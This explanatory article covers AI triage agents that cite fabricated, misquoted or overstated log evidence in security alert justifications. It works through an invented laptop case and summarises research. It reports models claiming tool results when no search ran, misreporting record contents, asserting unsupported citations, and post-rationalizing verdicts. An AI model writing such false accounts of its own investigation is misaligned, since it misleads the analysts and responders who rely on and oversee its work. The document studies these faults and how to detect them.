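# Fabricated and Misquoted Log Evidence in AI-Written Security Alert Justifications

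## From stored log to written justification

Large language models now investigate security alerts for companies and public bodies. The model searches the organisation's logs, decides whether the activity looks like an attack, and writes out its reasons, citing log entries, file fingerprints and the results of outside lookups. Some of these citations are false, either because the log entry does not exist or because its contents differ from what the model wrote. A reader can detect this only by looking up the entry.

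AI triage of security alerts is already widespread. Google Cloud reports that its triage agent has investigated more than five million alerts. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work. Triage and incident response were the most common use, appearing in 139 of the 325 posts that described a use. One poster complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, that the models "hallucinate evidence to prove it" after reaching a wrong conclusion. This is an anecdote from someone whose job the researchers could not verify, and it does not show how often the fault occurs.

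### Alerts, records and the first decision

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions and responds to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The SOC's main tool is the security information and event management system (SIEM), which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network. Analysts retrieve that data with queries, usually written in a different language for each product. The SIEM also runs queries and rules automatically, and it raises an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern.

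*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event broadly as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or the installation of an update. An event record is the log entry for an event, with fields such as the time, machine and user. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, produces some of the most useful event records on Windows machines. Its record of a process start includes the full command line of the new process and of its parent (the process that launched it), along with a hash of the program file (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024, *Sysmon v15.15*). A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that is the same for identical copies but changes if the file is altered.

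Analysts use parent fields from several records to reconstruct a process tree, a diagram of which program started which. Windows reuses process numbers, so two unrelated programs can have the same number at different times. Sysmon therefore gives every process a second identifier that stays unique.

Some evidence comes from outside the organisation. In a threat-intelligence lookup, an analyst or a tool sends a hash, an internet address or a domain name to a service that keeps information on known attacks. The agent described in Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* checks all three against Google Threat Intelligence and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flag each one.

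SOCs commonly divide their analysts into three tiers. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the first tier's main job as triage, which means deciding whether each alert is justified and how urgent it is. The second tier investigates escalated alerts in depth, and the third hunts for threats that no alert has caught and takes the cases that the second can't resolve. A first-tier analyst either closes an alert or escalates it. An unnecessary escalation wastes a colleague's time, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may never be looked at again.

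Most alerts are harmless. Of the 1,247 that Tsegai and colleagues sampled from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 1,022 had nothing to do with the attack, and 433 of those came from a single rule that fires when someone successfully logs in to a mail server. Sorting through alerts is repetitive, so SOCs want to automate it. Google's agent takes about 60 seconds for an average investigation.

### The path of one record

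In an invented example, a process on a finance department laptop, FIN-LT-07, starts PowerShell, a Windows command shell, at 09:14. The command it passes is encoded, so a person cannot read it at a glance. Attackers encode commands to hide what they are running, although some legitimate administration software does it too. An alert fires. The SIEM holds the process start as event 4471, and the record's parent field contains explorer.exe, the program behind the Windows desktop. Several steps separate this record from a sentence in a model's justification, and evidence can drop out or change at each one.

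Some log evidence is missing before the model searches for anything. Sysmon does not log network connections unless an administrator enables that option, and its configuration filters can exclude process starts as well. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts, so its SIEM misses whatever happens on the other two. The records that do arrive come in different formats. One source names a field "src_ip" where another uses "sourceAddress", and one records local time where another records UTC. The SIEM must reconcile these differences correctly before a search can find the right value.

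The model then picks a query from a menu or writes its own. The query sets which machines, time window and fields to search, and the model does not see anything outside those limits. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) builds and tests a pipeline in which the model chooses up to four prepared queries, may add one of its own in the database language SQL, and must also run a keyword search over the plain-text logs. A query also misses records that have not yet reached the SIEM, so Google's agent by default waits five minutes after an alert before it begins.

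The tool often returns a reduced result. Eilertsen and colleagues limited each SQL query to at most five rows. One sample query in their paper sorts the records by time, so under that limit it can return only the five earliest in the window, even if later ones are relevant. Other queries return counts instead of records. A query can also fail, for example from a syntax error, or run correctly and return an empty result because no records match. Tsegai and colleagues distinguished these two outcomes in the transcripts of the agents they tested. The distinction is easy to lose, but it matters because a failed query provides no evidence about the logs.

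The result then enters the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next words. In the simplest design, the rows go in more or less as the tool returned them. Eilertsen and colleagues instead use one model call to condense the results into a summary and a separate call, which receives only that summary, to issue the verdict. In their sample outputs, the summary reports 286 failed logins, concentrated on a user named daryl and coming from one address, and the verdict repeats the 286. These shortened samples contain no reference to the individual log lines or to the search that counted them. If the summary had contained a wrong figure, the call that issued the verdict would have had no raw lines to check it against.

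The model uses its context to write the justification, which is the text that supports its verdict. A justification is made up of claims, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own. "Encoded PowerShell ran at 09:14" is one claim and "Word started it" is another, even when they share a sentence. The model can change values as it writes, such as by replacing one program's name with another or adding a digit to a count. It can also change the strength of a statement, for example by describing a handful of failed logins as a password-guessing campaign.

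The model attaches citations to its claims. A citation such as "event 4471" is itself generated text, and it looks the same whether or not the record exists. It becomes dependable when the surrounding software keeps a binding, which is a link from the citation to one specific record. Without a binding, the citation may lead to the wrong record or to none.

The model reaches its verdict last, though the written justification often puts it first. Google's agent labels the alert a true or false positive, with a confidence level and a short explanation, and analysts can open the intermediate steps in a timeline. In the pipeline of Eilertsen and colleagues, the verdict is malicious, benign or uncertain, unless the model requests a second round of searching. In both systems, a reader cannot tell from the label alone which claims led to the verdict, or whether it would have been different without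 one of them.

### The alert on FIN-LT-07

In the invented case, the model calls the alert malicious and makes five claims to support this. The table compares each claim with what an analyst would find by opening the cited record, repeating the lookup or inspecting the search.

| | Claim in the justification | Evidence given | What the analyst would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Encoded PowerShell ran at 09:14 | Event 4471 | The record exists and matches the claim |
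| (b) | Word started it | Event 4471 | The parent process in the record is explorer.exe |
| (c) | It connected to 203.0.113.40 | Event 4490 | There is no event 4490 |
| (d) | 41 antivirus engines flag the file's hash | Threat-intelligence lookup | 4 engines flag it |
| (e) | No other host contacted that address | SIEM search | The search covered ten minutes |

The file in (d) must be one that the command left on the laptop, because the hash in event 4471 belongs to PowerShell itself, an ordinary part of Windows.

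Only claim (a) is supported as written. The other four fail in different ways, which the next section classifies, and some of them leave the underlying facts open. Event 4490 is not in the log, so the citation is false, but the laptop may still have contacted 203.0.113.40 through a connection that went unlogged. Claim (e) might also be true, but the model searched only ten minutes of logs, which cannot settle it, and a reader of the justification would not know the search was that short.

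Suppose the verdict is nevertheless right, and the user had landed on a web page with a fake "prove you are human" test, followed its instructions, and pasted a command into the Windows Run dialog. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) describes this kind of attack, which Microsoft has seen aimed at thousands of devices a day. The Run dialog is part of explorer.exe, so the parent field in event 4471 is consistent with this account. The field does not prove it, because explorer.exe also starts the programs that users double-click, but it gives a responder reason to check RunMRU, the registry key where Windows keeps a history of Run commands.

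A responder who believes claim (b), that Word was the parent process, will suspect a booby-trapped document. They will search mailboxes for the attachment and tighten macro settings, while the fake page stays reachable and the next employee pastes the same command. Where software acts directly on the model's output, as in the handful of fully autonomous set-ups that Nath and colleagues found in their posts, there may be nobody to notice that the document never turns up. The case file will also wrongly record an infection through Word. Organisations plan their defences from such files, and Nelson and colleagues expect root-cause analysis of past incidents to improve protection against later ones. A colleague who trusts claim (e) will accept a ten-minute search as proof that the attack stopped at one laptop, and will not search the rest of the day's logs. An evaluation that grades only the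 model's verdicts will count this case as a success despite these errors.

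## Fabricated, misquoted and overstated evidence defined

The word "hallucination" covers all four faulty claims about FIN-LT-07, although they need different corrections. An analyst who looks for event 4490 won't find it, but one who opens event 4471 can correct the parent process from the record. Repeating the ten-minute search gives the same result the model reported, because the error is in what the model concluded from it.

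### Classifying the faults

Fabricated evidence is a cited record, query, value or lookup result that does not exist. Claim (c) is a clear example because the SIEM holds no event 4490.

A model can also invent a search. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools and counted the runs in which an agent reported tool results although no tool call had executed. The share of such runs ranged from zero to 42.5%, depending on the model. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the range is a poor guide to current ones. Gurram also traces much of the problem to the surrounding software, which accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, then ended the run without executing the call. In a SOC, the equivalent is a sentence such as "a search of the mail logs found no attachment" when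 nobody searched the mail logs. Claim (d) would also be fabricated if the model had never sent the hash to a threat-intelligence service.

To show that a query never ran, a checker needs a complete list of the queries that did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the saved records of coding agents with a second log that they kept outside the agent software. SWE-agent, a widely used program, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model because it does not save the replies it rejects or the rejections themselves. A model's statement "I tried to query the mail logs" could therefore be true even if the saved records contain no such attempt.

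Misquoted evidence is a real record cited with content it does not contain. Claims (b) and (d) are misquotes because event 4471 and the lookup result both exist, but the model misreported their contents. Small changes matter more in logs than in prose. For example, if a model writes iexplore.exe instead of explorer.exe, it has named Internet Explorer rather than the Windows desktop.

A model can also misquote evidence by citing the wrong record for a correct value. Suppose the model had given the correct hash of the file left on the laptop but cited event 4471 for it. That record contains PowerShell's hash, so the citation is wrong, though an analyst could still use the hash the model gave. None of claims (a) to (e) has this fault, but it is easy to produce and hard to spot. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes a research assistant for a historical archive that used plain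 numbers both for documents and for scanned pages. All but two of the 17,807 document numbers were also valid scan numbers for some unrelated item. When the agent cited a document number as a scan, the link opened without an error and led to the wrong page. A check that only confirmed that the number existed would have passed the citation. Event numbers that restart on each machine create the same risk in a SIEM.

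Overstated evidence is a real record quoted correctly but said to show more than it does. Claim (e), with its ten-minute search, is an example. The fault is also common in statements about intent. Tsegai and colleagues use the term "benign trigger" for an alert whose rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern although the activity is legitimate in that environment. A justification for such an alert can quote every field accurately and still wrongly call the activity an attack. *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a 2026 classification of deceptive model outputs, also distinguishes between quoting a source accurately for a claim the source does not support and falsely claiming to have used a tool.

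*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation faults in American court filings into five categories: a case that does not exist, a case name attached to another case's reference number, a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a real case cited for something it did not decide. Log citations can have nearly the same faults, but a wrong page has no exact counterpart because a log citation usually points to a short record.

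The categories can overlap, as Liu and colleagues note of their own. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a study of 100 fabricated references in machine learning papers. Of these, 66 were wholly invented and 27 had some details corrupted, but all 100 combined more than one fault. For counting, it makes sense to check whether the record exists, then whether its content matches, then whether the conclusion follows, and to classify the citation by the first check it fails. Some citations are still hard to classify. Dai and colleagues asked three models to examine agent records and quote the passages they relied on, and 4%, 7% and 15% of the models' citations quoted passages that a text-matching rule could not find anywhere in the material. Such a passage may be invented or a garbled version of a real one.

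### Correct verdicts, true claims and supported claims

A verdict is correct if it matches what happened on the laptop. A claim is true if what it describes happened. A particular set of records supports a claim if those records establish it. These three properties do not always occur together. In the FIN-LT-07 case, the verdict is correct but claim (b) is false, and claim (c) may be true but the records do not support it.

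*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of when sources support a statement. It calls a statement *s* "attributable to identified sources" if a typical listener would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the set of passages the system supplies with the statement. In the paper's example, a passage with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the passage never states his age.

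Before applying the "according to" test, the reader has to restate the sentence so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It connected to 203.0.113.40" becomes "the PowerShell process on FIN-LT-07 connected to 203.0.113.40 on that morning". If nobody can tell what "it" refers to, the sentence fails without being checked against the source. Rashkin and colleagues had their annotators make this judgment without seeing the source, because they had found that people otherwise use it to fill gaps in the sentence. The annotators then applied the test strictly, failing any statement with misleading wording, missing context or a slightly changed detail. Under this test, "According to event 4471, encoded PowerShell ran at 09:14" passes, but "According to event 4471, Word started the PowerShell process" fails.

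The test deliberately leaves out whether the source is accurate, so two people with the same records can reach the same answer without first agreeing on what happened. If an intruder had forged event 4471, for example, claim (a) would be false, but the record would still support it.

Jeffries shows how a false claim can gain apparent support from a tool that works correctly. In one case, an archive held 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries wrote a false answer stating that the archive contained exactly 20 and asked three models to verify it against the tool's output. Across ten such cases, the models accepted the false answer all 30 times. When the output instead disclosed the full total, they rejected the false answer all 30 times. A strict reader might have rejected it even with the original output,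 which gave only the number of documents found.

A further test separated support from correctness. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had actually written and had two verifiers judge each one.

| Question put to the verifier | Accepted with the tool's output alone | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

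Changing the question made no useful difference when the verifiers lacked the facts. Even when they had the facts, they accepted most of the false answers if asked about support. That is defensible if "supported" means supported by what the agent saw. A support score therefore means little unless it is reported with the records used to judge support. A model whose query tool returns five rows can write a claim that those rows support but the full log contradicts.

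Correct verdicts can also be poorly supported. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the three examiners correctly named the fault a coding agent had been dealing with in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, but only 69%, 41% and 48% of their citations pointed to anything beyond the agent's own account of its work. The examiners' own estimates of those shares were 18 to 55 percentage points higher, so asking a model how well supported its answer is would have overstated the support.

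### Whether the cited record influenced the verdict

A model that writes "malicious, because event 4471 shows encoded PowerShell" may have reached its verdict from the alert's title and then attached a record that fits, though readers will naturally assume it based the verdict on event 4471. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sources that support an output from sources that helped produce it, chiefly training data in their work. They point out that finding a supporting source does little to explain why the model wrote what it did.

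In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to citations of retrieved documents. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a document that was in the model's context and had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have read the answer there, or it may have already known it and looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the citation which one happened.

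To look for it, Wallat and colleagues copied a short phrase from a model's answer into a document that did not otherwise support the answer, then ran the question again. When the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, it switched its citation to the altered version in 57% of cases. That result came from a single model, Command R+. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control with nothing planted. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer and cited the summary.

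Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. The control was zero on all four sets, so it did not lower these figures, but the two studies differed in model and scoring method. Both experiments used general-knowledge questions, which a model can often answer from its training. That training cannot include what happened on FIN-LT-07, although it may well include the fact that Word launching PowerShell is a familiar sign of attack. A moved citation also shows only that matching words can determine where a citation goes, and the model may still have used the Ledger article to find the answer.

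Testing whether a record influenced a model's conclusion requires removing or changing the record and running the model again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a method for search agents that deletes one document from a run, replays the remaining steps, and records whether the answer gets worse, the next search finds less relevant evidence or the agent needs more turns. Over 23,322 document observations, this measure had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a static score of each document's usefulness. For an alert, the equivalent would be to remove event 4471, or change its parent field, and run the investigation again. Few analysts will do this for a single case, and they do not need to before relying on a claim, because a record that supports the claim does so however the model arrived at it. The test is useful when an organisation wants to know whether its agent responds to evidence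 at all.

### What a missing binding does to a citation

To check whether a record supports a claim, a reader must know which record the citation refers to. The text "event 4471" may be enough to identify the record if the number is unique, but agents often cite their inputs by short labels such as "in-3", which mean something only within one run. A binding preserves the link from such a label to a record. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a reader has the label and the records but not the link. It is a digital forensics study of saved agent logs and involved no SIEM or security alerts.

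The logs came from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank where AI agents carry out tasks such as paying bills. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short account of what it was doing and a list, called the Basis, of the inputs it was citing. From 96 saved runs, the researchers used a fixed rule to select one action and one text value within it, such as an account number. The rule produced 64 usable cases. Two models then read the evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with their extended reasoning switched off. They answered three questions about each case:

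1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier external records contain the value?
3. Which of those records does the agent's Basis cite?

The third answer, *J*, is the set of earlier records that contain the value and appear in the Basis once its labels have been translated. In symbols, *J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*}, where *H* is the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* is the set of labels in the Basis, and *m* is the table that translates a label into a record. A reader can find *H* by searching the text, but generally needs the table to work out *J*.

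In one case, the agent opened a bill containing the recipient's account number, sent money to that account, and gave its Basis as in-3. The evidence came in two versions. Both included the tool log and the agent's account of its actions, and one also had a table with a row linking in-3 to the bill. Neither included the user's request, so the only justified answer to the first question was that the evidence was insufficient. The answer to the second question was the bill in both versions. The bill was a justified answer to the third question only in the version with the table.

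Sonnet answered "the bill" to the third question both times. Without the table, this was a sensible guess because no other earlier record contained the account number, but in-3 could have been the label of something else. Yun and colleagues therefore used several scores to distinguish correct answers from justified ones. Both of Sonnet's answers were correct according to the complete log. On "grounded correctness", which gives a point only for the answer that the supplied evidence justifies, Sonnet scored zero without the table and one with it. It would have earned the point without the table if it had declined to answer. A separate score counts only grounded answers that commit to a finding, so a reader cannot score well by always abstaining.

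Settling 28 of the 64 cases required the table. In the other 36, the agent had omitted the Basis or the answer was an empty set either way. The results for the 28 cases follow.

| Reader and evidence | Justified abstentions | Supported findings | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported assertions that matched the full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
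| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet could still find the values and answered the second question correctly in all 64 cases, but it asserted a citation it could not have established in 26 of the 28 cases. Comparing its answers with the full log would have missed most of this problem, because 22 of those 26 guesses were right. By that measure, adding the table raised Sonnet's score on the third question only from 46 to 49 out of 64, while grounded correctness rose from 26 to 49.

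Agreement between the readers did not guarantee that an answer was supported. In 11 of the 64 cases without the table, both gave an answer that matched the full log but lacked support. Replacing labels like in-3 with random strings, to remove any hint in the numbering, left Sonnet's count at 26 and reduced Luna's from 21 to 14. An earlier part of the study suggests that the agent's account, with its untranslated labels, leads readers to make unsupported assertions. With only the tool log, both readers correctly abstained on the third question in all 64 cases. When they also had the agent's account, they made 27 and 28 unsupported assertions.

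Yun and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that matched text and looked up labels in whatever evidence it received. It was right in every case, including the 28 where it abstained because the table it needed was missing. A perfect result is expected, since the program follows the same rules as the scoring, but it shows that questions of this type don't need a language model. Even with the table, each model gave 15 ungrounded answers out of 64. The most common error in the table conditions was adding a record that did not belong. Every record named in the wrong answers was in the evidence, so these were errors of attribution, not fabrications.

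The study's error rates are not a reliable guide to error rates in a SOC, because the cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank and each model answered once per condition. The researchers also removed the tables themselves, so the study gives no estimate of how often real systems lose them. But the same problem arises in a SOC if a triage agent's software discards the link between a label and a SIEM record, because an analyst can then find a record that fits the claim without knowing whether it is the one the agent cited.

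### Hard cases

Justifications seldom copy a log field exactly, so defining misquotation as any difference from the log would mislabel a lot of accurate writing.

A time converted correctly between zones is still supported. If event 4471 holds 08:14 UTC and the laptop is in Paris in winter, "09:14 Paris time" is supported, because a fixed rule converts one to the other. "09:14 UTC" is misquoted, and a bare "09:14" is ambiguous unless the justification states its time zone somewhere. Gurram's checker converts dates and times to a common format before comparing them. Without the time conversion, the agents' measured accuracy fell from 46.8% to 44.1%, because the checker marked sound answers wrong for their formatting.

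A shortened command line is harder to judge because it depends on what the model left out. Encoded commands can run to thousands of characters, so quoting them in full is often impractical. A cut is acceptable if the text marks it and the missing part would not change the reader's conclusion. For example, a PowerShell command might delete a folder of backups but end with the option -WhatIf, which makes PowerShell only list what it would have deleted. If a justification drops that option, every character it quotes is real, but the reader would wrongly conclude that the command deleted the backups. Under the strict standard of Rashkin and colleagues, missing context of this kind is enough to make the claim unsupported.

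No single record can support a count of many events. If a model reports 286 failed logins, opening any one of the records confirms only that one login failed. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) summarises the distinction database researchers draw between where-provenance, the one place from which a value was copied, and why-provenance, a set of inputs that suffices to explain a result. A process name has where-provenance, but a count needs why-provenance, so its citation should lead to the query and the full set of matching records. The citation should also include any limit on how many rows the tool could return, so that a reader can tell whether 286 is the total number of failed logins or only the number returned.

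When logs are redacted, the model and the checker may have seen different versions. Suppose the SIEM replaces user names with the placeholder REDACTED. "The user field is redacted" is supported, while "daryl ran the command" is fabricated if the model made the name up. If the model saw the unredacted log and the checker can't, the same sentence may be true and properly sourced, so the checker should mark it as unresolved. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on tool results that reported success but contained the placeholder instead of the value. The model's reply was dishonest by the paper's definition in 45.3% of 86 such cases. That definition includes passing on the placeholder as the value and refusing for an invented reason, so the figure is not a rate of made-up names. The rate of dishonest replies was zero when the tool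 reported a server error or a timeout instead.

Last, a record may disappear after the model cites it. Suppose the SIEM deletes event 4471 at the end of a 90-day retention period. Claim (a) was supported when the model wrote it, but a lookup on day 91 gives the same result as a lookup of event 4490. Without other evidence, the later reader can only mark the claim unresolved, not fabricated, which is why Yun and colleagues recommend recording which version of the evidence a finding relied on. Saving a copy with the justification solves most of the problem, provided the software that saves it is reliable. Dai and colleagues made one agent program write false records in 28 runs while protecting them with a hash chain, a series of linked fingerprints that exposes later changes. The chain passed verification every time because nobody had altered the records after the program wrote them.

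## How false evidence enters a justification

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, favouring tokens that fit the text so far. When event 4471 is in the context, its parent field makes "explorer.exe" a likely answer to the question of what started PowerShell. "Word" is also likely, because it fits a familiar pattern of attack. False evidence becomes more likely when the record is missing, cut short or easily confused with nearby records, and when the prompt requires an answer that the records don't contain.

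### Familiar values in place of missing ones

When a sentence needs a value that is not in the context, the model can either write that the value is missing or fill in one that often appears in similar sentences. Standard port numbers, default folder names and private network addresses are easy to fill in this way.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026) measures how often models invent an address they have been asked to find. An IoC, or indicator of compromise, is a trace of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash. The researchers took 336 JavaScript programs from a public collection of algorithms, planted an IP address in each, and made twelve disguised versions of every program, giving 4,368 files in all. The milder disguises included renaming variables, adding code that never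 runs, and using Base64, which rewrites data as letters and digits in a standard way that anyone can reverse. The stronger ones encrypted the address but left the key and the decryption routine in the file. Each model was asked whether a file contained an indicator and had to answer YES, NO or DON'T KNOW, giving the value if it answered YES.

Four of the five models answered YES for every file at the five unencrypted levels. Encryption cut detection to almost nothing for all of them.

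| Model | Answered YES | YES answers with the right value | DON'T KNOW answers | Invented values, as a share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.5% | 87.7% | 0 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.6% | 99.4% | 37 | 0.23% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.5% | 99.7% | 94 | 0.11% |
| Grok-2 | 35% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Command-R7B | 22.8% | 100% | 625 | 0% |

All five models are now old, so the rates matter less than the pattern of the errors. One address, 192.168.17.101, accounts for 206 of the 225 wrong values the paper lists. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet gave only about 15 wrong values between them, so at least 190 of the 206 must have come from Gemini. Gemini was repeating one error, since random copying mistakes would have produced many different addresses.

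Morales and colleagues suggest that models fall back on a private address, the kind used inside home and office networks, when they cannot decode encrypted text. Their totals fit this explanation poorly. Gemini answered YES to 38.5% of queries, almost exactly five levels out of thirteen, and the paper reports that it did so throughout the unencrypted levels and hardly ever at the others. Most of its wrong addresses must therefore have come from files where the real address was readable or only lightly disguised. Gemini may have made the same mistake each time it decoded similar Base64 strings, or it may have copied an address from the prompt, which included a sample of the answer format. The skew toward private addresses shows that the error was systematic, but a learned default is only one possible cause.

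An error like this is hard to catch. The researchers' software checked that each answer had the format of an IP address, and 192.168.17.101 does. Running the same model again might well return the same address, which would look like confirmation. Many organisations have a real machine at that address, so a responder who trusted the answer could disconnect the wrong computer.

### Inventions in detection rules

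Giving a model more material can lead it to fabricate more. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 open-weight models write rules for Snort, a program that watches network traffic for signs of attack. Every prompt described a network and its known vulnerabilities, and some also included exploit code, which demonstrates how to attack a vulnerability. They counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address that did not belong to the given network, or if its description referred to a vulnerability or exploit unconnected with the ones supplied. The share of hallucinated rules rose from 2.81% without exploit code to 12.91% with it, and wrong addresses were the more common fault.

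The researchers offer several explanations. Adding exploit code increased the average input from about 7,500 tokens to more than 58,000, which gave the models more to confuse. Exploit code often contains sample addresses, and a model may copy one into the rule without adapting it. The code also encourages a model to write a narrower rule, which needs specific values where a general rule can use "any". Some models may also have memorised addresses from public Snort rules during training. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the first three factors because adding the exploit code introduced them together.

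In the benchmark of Morales and colleagues, the value the model had to recover was often hidden from it. Here the prompt contained many addresses, some in the wrong role. A sample address copied from exploit code does appear in the source, so calling it fabricated would lead a reviewer to look for the wrong fault. The same error could occur in triage if the software adds a threat report to the prompt and the model then lists one of the report's addresses as one that FIN-LT-07 contacted.

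Exploit code also raised the share of rules with valid syntax, from 67.23% to 74.83%. A team that tested only whether the rules compiled would have concluded that the longer prompt was better. The automatic count of hallucinations covered only addresses and references to vulnerabilities and exploits, so it did not include wrong port numbers. One security expert who reviewed the rules noticed that a rule had port 22, the standard port for the remote-login protocol SSH, although the server used port 2222.

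### Long strings and long lists

To copy a string, a model has to track its position in the source. It can do this by searching the source for the last few characters it wrote and copying what follows. This works well for hashes because their characters look random, so a short sequence rarely occurs twice. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on strings made of one repeated character. In three recorded cases with 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many, stopped early or returned nothing.

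This suggests that a current model will usually copy a lone hash correctly, although it can still attach the hash to the wrong file. Other log values look riskier to copy. Encoded PowerShell contains many near-repeats, because Windows stores each ordinary letter with a zero byte and Base64 turns many of those bytes into the letter A. Identifiers of processes on the same machine can start with the same characters, so a model might begin copying one and finish with another. Both risks are inferences from the copying mechanism, since the experiment did not use logs.

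A model can also omit or duplicate items when it copies a long list. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) examines this problem in models that must copy a large set of constants into a program, and attributes it to the model losing track of its progress during a long output. The program can still run without an error. Similarly, a justification could list only 58 of 60 contacted addresses. An analyst who looks up each listed address in the SIEM will find it there and have no reason to suspect that two are missing.

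### Truncated and summarised results

Truncation does limited damage when the model can see it. When Sethi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash results that ended before the value it needed, it replied dishonestly in only 3.5% of cases. Hidden truncation is more dangerous, as in Jeffries's archive experiment, where the tool left out documents without showing how many.

Summaries remove detail less obviously. "286 failed logins for daryl from one address" may be accurate but omit that the last attempt succeeded, or that twelve of them targeted a different server. If a later model call requires the missing detail, the model may fill it in from general knowledge of attacks. In long investigations, software may also drop or compress early results to make room for new ones.

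*SherAgent* (Li, Shen et al., 2026) studied an AI investigation tool in the SOC of an internet company with billions of users. The tool gave a model little guidance on what to query or where to look next. Long investigations outgrew the model's context, and queries returned so many fields that the model overlooked important ones. In one case, Python contacted a malicious address while running a script that had arrived as a text document inside a zip archive. The command line showed that the document had been renamed as a script. The tool retrieved the command line along with all the other fields, but it missed the renaming and never found the original file.

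SherAgent, the replacement they built, stores the investigation as a tree outside the conversation. Each branch records two things, such as a process and a file, with their relationship and the time. The software gives the model the tree at every step, so early findings do not depend on the model's summary of them. The study compared whole systems, so it does not show how much the tree alone contributed.

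### Similar events merged into one

Security logs contain many nearly identical records. Suppose PowerShell starts on FIN-LT-07 at 09:14 under the user's account and again at 09:41 under an account that runs backups. A justification might attribute the 09:41 command to the user. Every value would come from a real record, so a text search for any one of them would find a match.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Gurram's experiment with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Gurram intercepted an agent's first tool call and changed one argument to a plausible but wrong value, such as Manchester for London or one patient's number for another's. The agent could detect the change only from the tool's reply. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The increase was 44.7 percentage points where the altered call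 ran without an error.

Those figures show how seldom an agent recovers from a mix-up, but they don't measure how often models cause one. They also include cases where the agent noticed the problem and gave up. For a SOC, this means an agent that queries the wrong laptop can get valid records back and may well attribute them to the right one.

### Misread fields and tool output

Field names are short and often ambiguous. A Windows login record has one field for the account that requested the login and another for the account that logged in, and both field names end in "UserName". A model that confuses the two fields will attribute the activity to the wrong person, even though the name it quotes is in the record.

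Models also guess field names when the software does not supply them. Gurram's prompts listed the tools but not their parameters, and agents wrote "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". Some copied the placeholder "param" from the example. Those tools rejected the calls, but a SIEM may accept a query on a nonexistent field and return no rows. A model can then mistake the empty result for evidence that nothing happened.

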